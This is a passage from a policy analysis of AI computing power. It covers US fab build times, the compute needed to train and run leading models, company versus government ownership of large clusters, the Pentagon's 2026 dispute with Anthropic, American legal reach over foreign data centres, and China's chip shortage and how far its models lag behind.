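TSMC might help. Wei said in October that the company was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, and that different kinds of partnership were possible as long as TSMC ran the factory. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes the company as increasingly open about its bargaining power. TSMC's involvement would make Terafab's schedule more credible, but the plant would then depend on the Taiwanese company whose dominance it might otherwise reduce.

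### How long a new fab takes to add AI chips

Judging by TSMC's first two Arizona fabs, a new American fab takes four to five years to go from announcement to volume production. Customers then have to test their own designs on the new line, and the chips still need packaging, memory and servers. An American fab announced in early 2027 would therefore probably add useful numbers of AI chips in about 2031 or 2032.

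A determined company could probably build faster. TSMC's plan for Tainan suggests that an experienced builder with suppliers nearby needs less than two years. In Arizona, TSMC could have shortened the wait by ordering and installing equipment as soon as the building was ready. Faster permits and an early start on subsidies might bring the total for an American site closer to three years, although nobody has yet shown this at a leading-edge plant.

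The wait could also be much longer. Intel's Ohio plant was delayed because the company started building before it had enough customers, and shortages and reviews added two years to Micron's. A newcomer without TSMC's experience would have to learn how to make a high share of working chips, and it couldn't start learning until the machines were running.

Expanding packaging would raise US output of finished AI chips sooner than building new fabs would. The first Arizona fab already makes more processors than the country can package into AI chips, and packaging plants from Amkor and TSMC should begin to close that gap in 2028 and 2029. A fab that a government agrees to subsidise today would open after these plants, by which time most of the AI chips now in use will have reached the end of their four-year life.

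## Who could train and run the most capable models

New fabs and government data centres would add to the supply of chips, but influence over advanced AI depends on what the chips' owners can do with them. Only a few companies have a cluster large enough to train a leading model, while a couple of servers can run one copy of it.

### What training and running require

Developers rarely publish how much compute their best models use, so the size of their clusters is the best guide. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate that xAI's Colossus, the largest cluster in March 2025, could perform about 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second with its 200,000 chips. At 40% of that speed, three months of training comes to:

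2 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 60 times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. Isambard-AI, the larger of Britain's first two public AI machines, would take about nine years to do the same work.

The compute needed to train a leading model also keeps rising. Pilz and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. By 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues no longer thought a 100 MW site, with about 50,000 current chips, was large enough to train a leading model.

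Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Amazon's Ergo is the most capable American model whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists it at 1.1 trillion weights, of which it uses 55 billion for each *token*, a word or part of a word. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 1.1 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold a copy with some room left for users' text. Isambard-AI could hold about 340 copies.

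Running a model for millions of people is much more demanding. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each weight it uses, so Ergo performs about 110 billion operations per token. The compute in the three-month training run above could therefore process about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models for other businesses, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day. If all of that traffic went to a model of Ergo's size, Fireworks would use as much compute in under five months as the entire training run did.

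A country that wants to supply its whole economy with AI services needs computing capacity on the scale of a large training cluster, even if it never trains a model.

### Companies' growing share of large clusters

In 2019 the American government owned the most powerful AI cluster in the world. To trace how ownership has changed since, Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers, mostly from company announcements, the TOP500 list and records of notable models. Each system had at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. Companies owned less than 40% of these systems' total computing power in 2019 and about 80% in early 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, and the public and private sectors jointly owned the rest.

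Epoch AI finds that public computing capacity grew 1.8-fold a year and private capacity 2.7-fold. If both rates continued, the public share would fall to about 8% by the end of 2026. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but the shift towards private capacity is too large for gaps in the data to explain. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true public share is probably lower than the dataset suggests.

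The next table lists the largest known system at several dates. The capacity in the last row comes from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). The cost in that row is a rough estimate based on Epoch AI's prices for servers and networks.

| Date | Largest known system | Owner | Size in H100 equivalents | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
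| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 3,500 | $200 million |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 14,600 | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24,600 | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | $7 billion |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1.1 million | About $24 billion |

Governments kept buying bigger machines, but companies could fund much bigger ones because they had customers who would pay for them. Pilz and colleagues also cite a finding that universities' share of large machine learning models fell from around 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

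Ownership understates what public bodies can use, since they can rent commercial chips for unclassified work.

### Government plans beside company spending

Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect America's largest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, or around 2% of the country's economic output. That is roughly $1.8 billion a day. The table converts the main government plans into days of company spending, using approximate exchange rates.

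| Plan | Cost | Equivalent company spending |
|---|---|---|
| All of the Pentagon's Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46 billion | 25 days |
| AI Arsenal, part of that plan | $29.5 billion | 16 days |
| EU gigafactories, including private money | €30 billion | 19 days |
| Chips for US intelligence agencies | $9 billion | 5 days |
| Britain's new AI supercomputer | £750 million | 13 hours |

Most of this government money is still only a request or a target, and some of it would be spread over several years. Companies would keep spending during that time, so the comparison overstates government spending relative to company spending.

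The AI Arsenal is the only plan in the table that might give a government enough hardware to train a leading model. Its roughly 390,000 chips would equal nearly a million H100s, because each current chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s. That is close to the capacity of Colossus 2 today. But the Pentagon intends to spread the equipment over several sites, and would probably wait at least two years for the first large site. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record will be about five times as high in two years.

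One of the 5 GW clusters that IFP proposes would have a larger effect, because filled with current chips it would equal about 6.3 million H100s, slightly more than the five leading developers were using in total in December 2025. It would let those companies train much larger models and might help a rival that could afford to rent the site, but it would not make the government any more able to train a model itself.

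Chips alone are also not enough to produce a leading model. Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI computing power, yet Raschka ranks its model Ergo behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the much smaller Chinese company Moonshot. Amazon may not have put its best resources into Ergo, but the ranking still suggests that a ministry with a large cluster would need researchers, data and methods that it could not buy from a chipmaker.

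Public supercomputers can train useful models below the level of the most capable ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers, then released the weights, data and code. Researchers can examine such a model in ways that most developers do not allow.

### The NSA, the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 tested how far the American government could do without a particular developer. The Pentagon had demanded access to Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", and labelled the company a supply chain risk when Anthropic refused.

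The NSA, although part of the Defense Department, kept using Anthropic's Mythos. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorised this to work around the chip shortage, because Mythos could run on older chips than the newest versions of ChatGPT could.

By May, officials were finalising a classified contract with Anthropic for the NSA. It left out the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause and barred use of the company's model on Americans' data. The White House wanted other companies to accept a similar contract.

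The shortage probably strengthened Anthropic's position, but the agencies gave up less than the Pentagon would have. Officials said the agencies were comfortable with the limits because the law already restricts what the NSA and CIA can collect about Americans. The contract is weak evidence that a developer can impose terms an agency strongly opposes.

The rest of the Pentagon moved to other suppliers. On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of its classified work had left Anthropic's models and that he expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The legal dispute was still open because the Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law and an appeals court in Washington had not suspended it.

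The Pentagon could switch suppliers within about half a year because OpenAI and xAI also sold leading models and accepted its terms. Michael said that, whatever the cause of the dispute, relying on a single model had been a mistake because any developer might fall behind. His solution was to buy from several developers.

More chips would have given the NSA a similar choice. If every leading developer had refused the government's terms, the agencies could have used an open model such as Ergo without its developer's permission, although Ergo is about six months behind the best public models.

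The intelligence agencies also depended on Amazon, which could not quickly install the chips that ChatGPT needed.

Software limits can also make models less useful to government staff, and a larger cluster would not fix them. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's own AI platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect the models to their email.

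### American legal reach over foreign data centres

The Pentagon could punish an American company under American law. Richardson and colleagues examined how much computing power abroad the United States might also reach through the companies that operate it. They used the same query in Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for national computing projects in each of 193 countries. They checked the sources by hand and recorded up to 26 facts about each project, including its value, owner and operator. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

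The 775 projects they found were worth $360 billion. To estimate the worldwide total, Richardson and colleagues combined the 48% of that value that American companies operated with an industry estimate that the United States itself hosts 54% of data centre capacity:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76, or 76%

The 54% figure covers cloud data centres in general. Epoch AI's more recent estimates put 72% of AI compute in the United States and about 10% in China. American firms operated 56% of the study's AI projects by value. If they operate the same share of AI compute outside the United States and China, and none in China, American law could reach about 82% of the world's AI compute.

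Both results are rough because the data predate much of the recent construction, include planned projects, and are sparse for China. The American share could be from 48% to 84%, depending on who runs the 36% of the value with no known operator.

Officials can have legal authority over machines without knowing what those machines are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot tell how Chinese companies use the American chips they rent unless operators have to identify their customers.

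Hosting a data centre gives other countries less independence than ministers often claim. Richardson and colleagues could confirm domestic operators for only 11% of the AI projects by value. In every project whose chips they could identify, at least some were American designs. The United States could therefore restrict later chip deliveries even to sites with no American operator.

American control of the hardware also has little effect on which models people run. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's lead in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread. A company can download a Chinese model's weights and run the model in an American-owned data centre.

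### China as a test of scarce chips

China has plenty of electricity, large technology companies and a government committed to making chips at home, but American export controls limit the hardware it can buy. Its experience is therefore the best evidence of how a chip shortage affects a country's AI.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat they could remove, which indicates how much power the computers can draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Their estimate is about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.

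Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power, and OpenAI's site at Abilene already had about three times as much in December 2025. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites might match or slightly exceed Horinger, but they found no Chinese site close to the leading American ones.

Weaker chips also make Chinese compute expensive. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's cost at $6.4 billion and the power of its computing equipment at 170 MW. The cost is about $79,000 per H100 equivalent, compared with $30,000 at a typical American site with current Nvidia chips. Horinger also needs about 2.6 times as much power for the same computing capacity. Abundant electricity therefore offsets only part of the disadvantage.

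*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The main limit on Huawei is its supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects China to make much more of this memory by 2028, but by then Nvidia's chips will do about nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory. These forecasts imply that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 1% of Nvidia's if it had to rely on domestic memory alone, and still only about 11% if it also obtained ten times that much through smuggling.

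Domestic chipmaking gives China a supply that Washington cannot simply cut off, but far too few chips to match American companies. Japan or Europe could do better because they can buy equipment that export controls deny to China.

### What China would lose without overseas compute

Chinese companies make up part of the shortage by renting chips abroad. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, reports that foreign cloud services give them access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026. It expects this to rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

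ChinaTalk estimates China's total computing capacity at about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, including rented Western capacity, by adding up known and suspected supplies. A second estimate, based on the work Chinese companies need to do, gives 2.8 million but depends heavily on guesswork. If these totals and the rental figure cover similar periods, overseas compute makes up more than a third of China's capacity. Losing it would leave China with about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, roughly what OpenAI alone was using in December 2025.

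The United States has begun to restrict this access. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a new rule on remote access in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The commentary expresses doubt that closing this gap will be enough, and says that about $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had already reached Chinese companies and the military. Nvidia's chief executive testified that the company had broken no trade laws.

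Chinese developers could keep training models if they lost access to foreign chips. Epoch AI expects them to use weaker domestic chips when necessary, at extra cost, but to prefer Western ones because Chinese chips come with less reliable software. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei's chips delayed one of DeepSeek's models. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic chips. If those chips were as fast as the Ascend 910C, the cluster matched the computing power of about 38,000 H100s, or roughly seven Isambard-AIs.

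### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Despite this shortage, the best Chinese open model is close to the American models. Raschka measures the gap as the time since the first public closed model reached the open model's score on a combined index of AI tests. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Ergo trailed by 177 days.

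The best open models have not clearly fallen further behind as American clusters have grown. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. These are selected releases, so they do not establish a trend.

Other methods give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla compared models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and their task length doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore:

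5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also cites an average gap of about four months on an index from Epoch AI. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the American lead at six to nine months, while Brookings puts it at "several months or more". These gaps are all much smaller than the difference in hardware would suggest.

Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If the compute for leading training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, a sevenfold advantage equals 14 to 17 months of growth. The measured gap between the two countries' models is well below that, so Chinese developers must be making up for much of their disadvantage in other ways.

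One explanation is that a company can direct scarce chips to its most important work. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls can more easily weaken a whole AI industry than stop a single training run. Moonshot may have enough chips to train one excellent model, while China as a whole has too few to test as many ideas, support as many developers or serve as many customers as the United States. The gap in spending is larger than the gap in model quality. According to Brookings, Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in one.

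Chinese developers have also learned from American models. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) attributes their progress to smuggled chips, rented chips and *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation lets a developer benefit from a rival's training run without paying for it. A secure data centre offers little protection against this if the rival sells access to its model.

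The US government and American developers acted against all three in November 2026, and Parekh suggests that the American lead could grow to nine months. The current gap can't confirm or refute that prediction, because Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro before the new rule took effect. Anthropic similarly argues that stricter controls on chips and distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. It competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from both controls.

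The comparison may also understate the American lead because it covers only models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Tests can also miss weaknesses, and Cloutier and colleagues warn that every benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. But they judge that Kimi K3 can do much of the commercial coding work that made Anthropic's models so profitable.

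With open models three months behind closed ones, a thief who copies a model already on sale may gain only a few months' advantage. Stealing an unreleased model, or the methods used to train it, could help an adversary much more. The strictest security is therefore most useful where developers keep their newest models and research, and less useful for older models on government or foreign sites.

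### How each option changes control

The table compares the main options by four kinds of control. It shows what would happen if each plan succeeded. A "leading model" is one that matches the best models at the time.

| Option | Who could train a leading model | Who could run one | Who could inspect the data centre | Who could cut off the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data centres with security conditions | The same few companies, on larger clusters | Developers and their customers | Owners, and agencies if the terms allow | Owners and operators, and the government if a tenant breaks the terms |
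| Government-owned data centres | The government, but only with a very large cluster and a developer's expertise | Approved agencies, if a developer supplies the weights | The government, and outsiders only with its permission | The government, though developers could withhold new models |
| Classified data centres run by contractors | The same few companies, at their own sites | Approved agencies, if a developer supplies the weights | The government and the contractor | The contractor, within the limits of its contract |
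| Public compute for researchers and firms | The same few companies, while public users train smaller models | Researchers and firms, mainly with open models slightly behind the leaders | The public body that runs the machine | The host government, while foreign suppliers could withhold replacement chips |
| Domestic chip plants | Whoever can buy enough chips | Whoever can buy or rent chips | No change, although the host could count chips as they leave the plant | The host could redirect finished chips, but foreign suppliers could withhold memory or equipment |
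| Data centres shared among allies | Mostly American companies | Developers and customers in member countries | The host, the operator and possibly the operator's home government | The host and the operator, while the United States could stop new chips |
| A verified international limit | Nobody above the agreed limit | Users of registered data centres | Inspectors whom the member states accept | Member states, by halting chip deliveries or closing sites |
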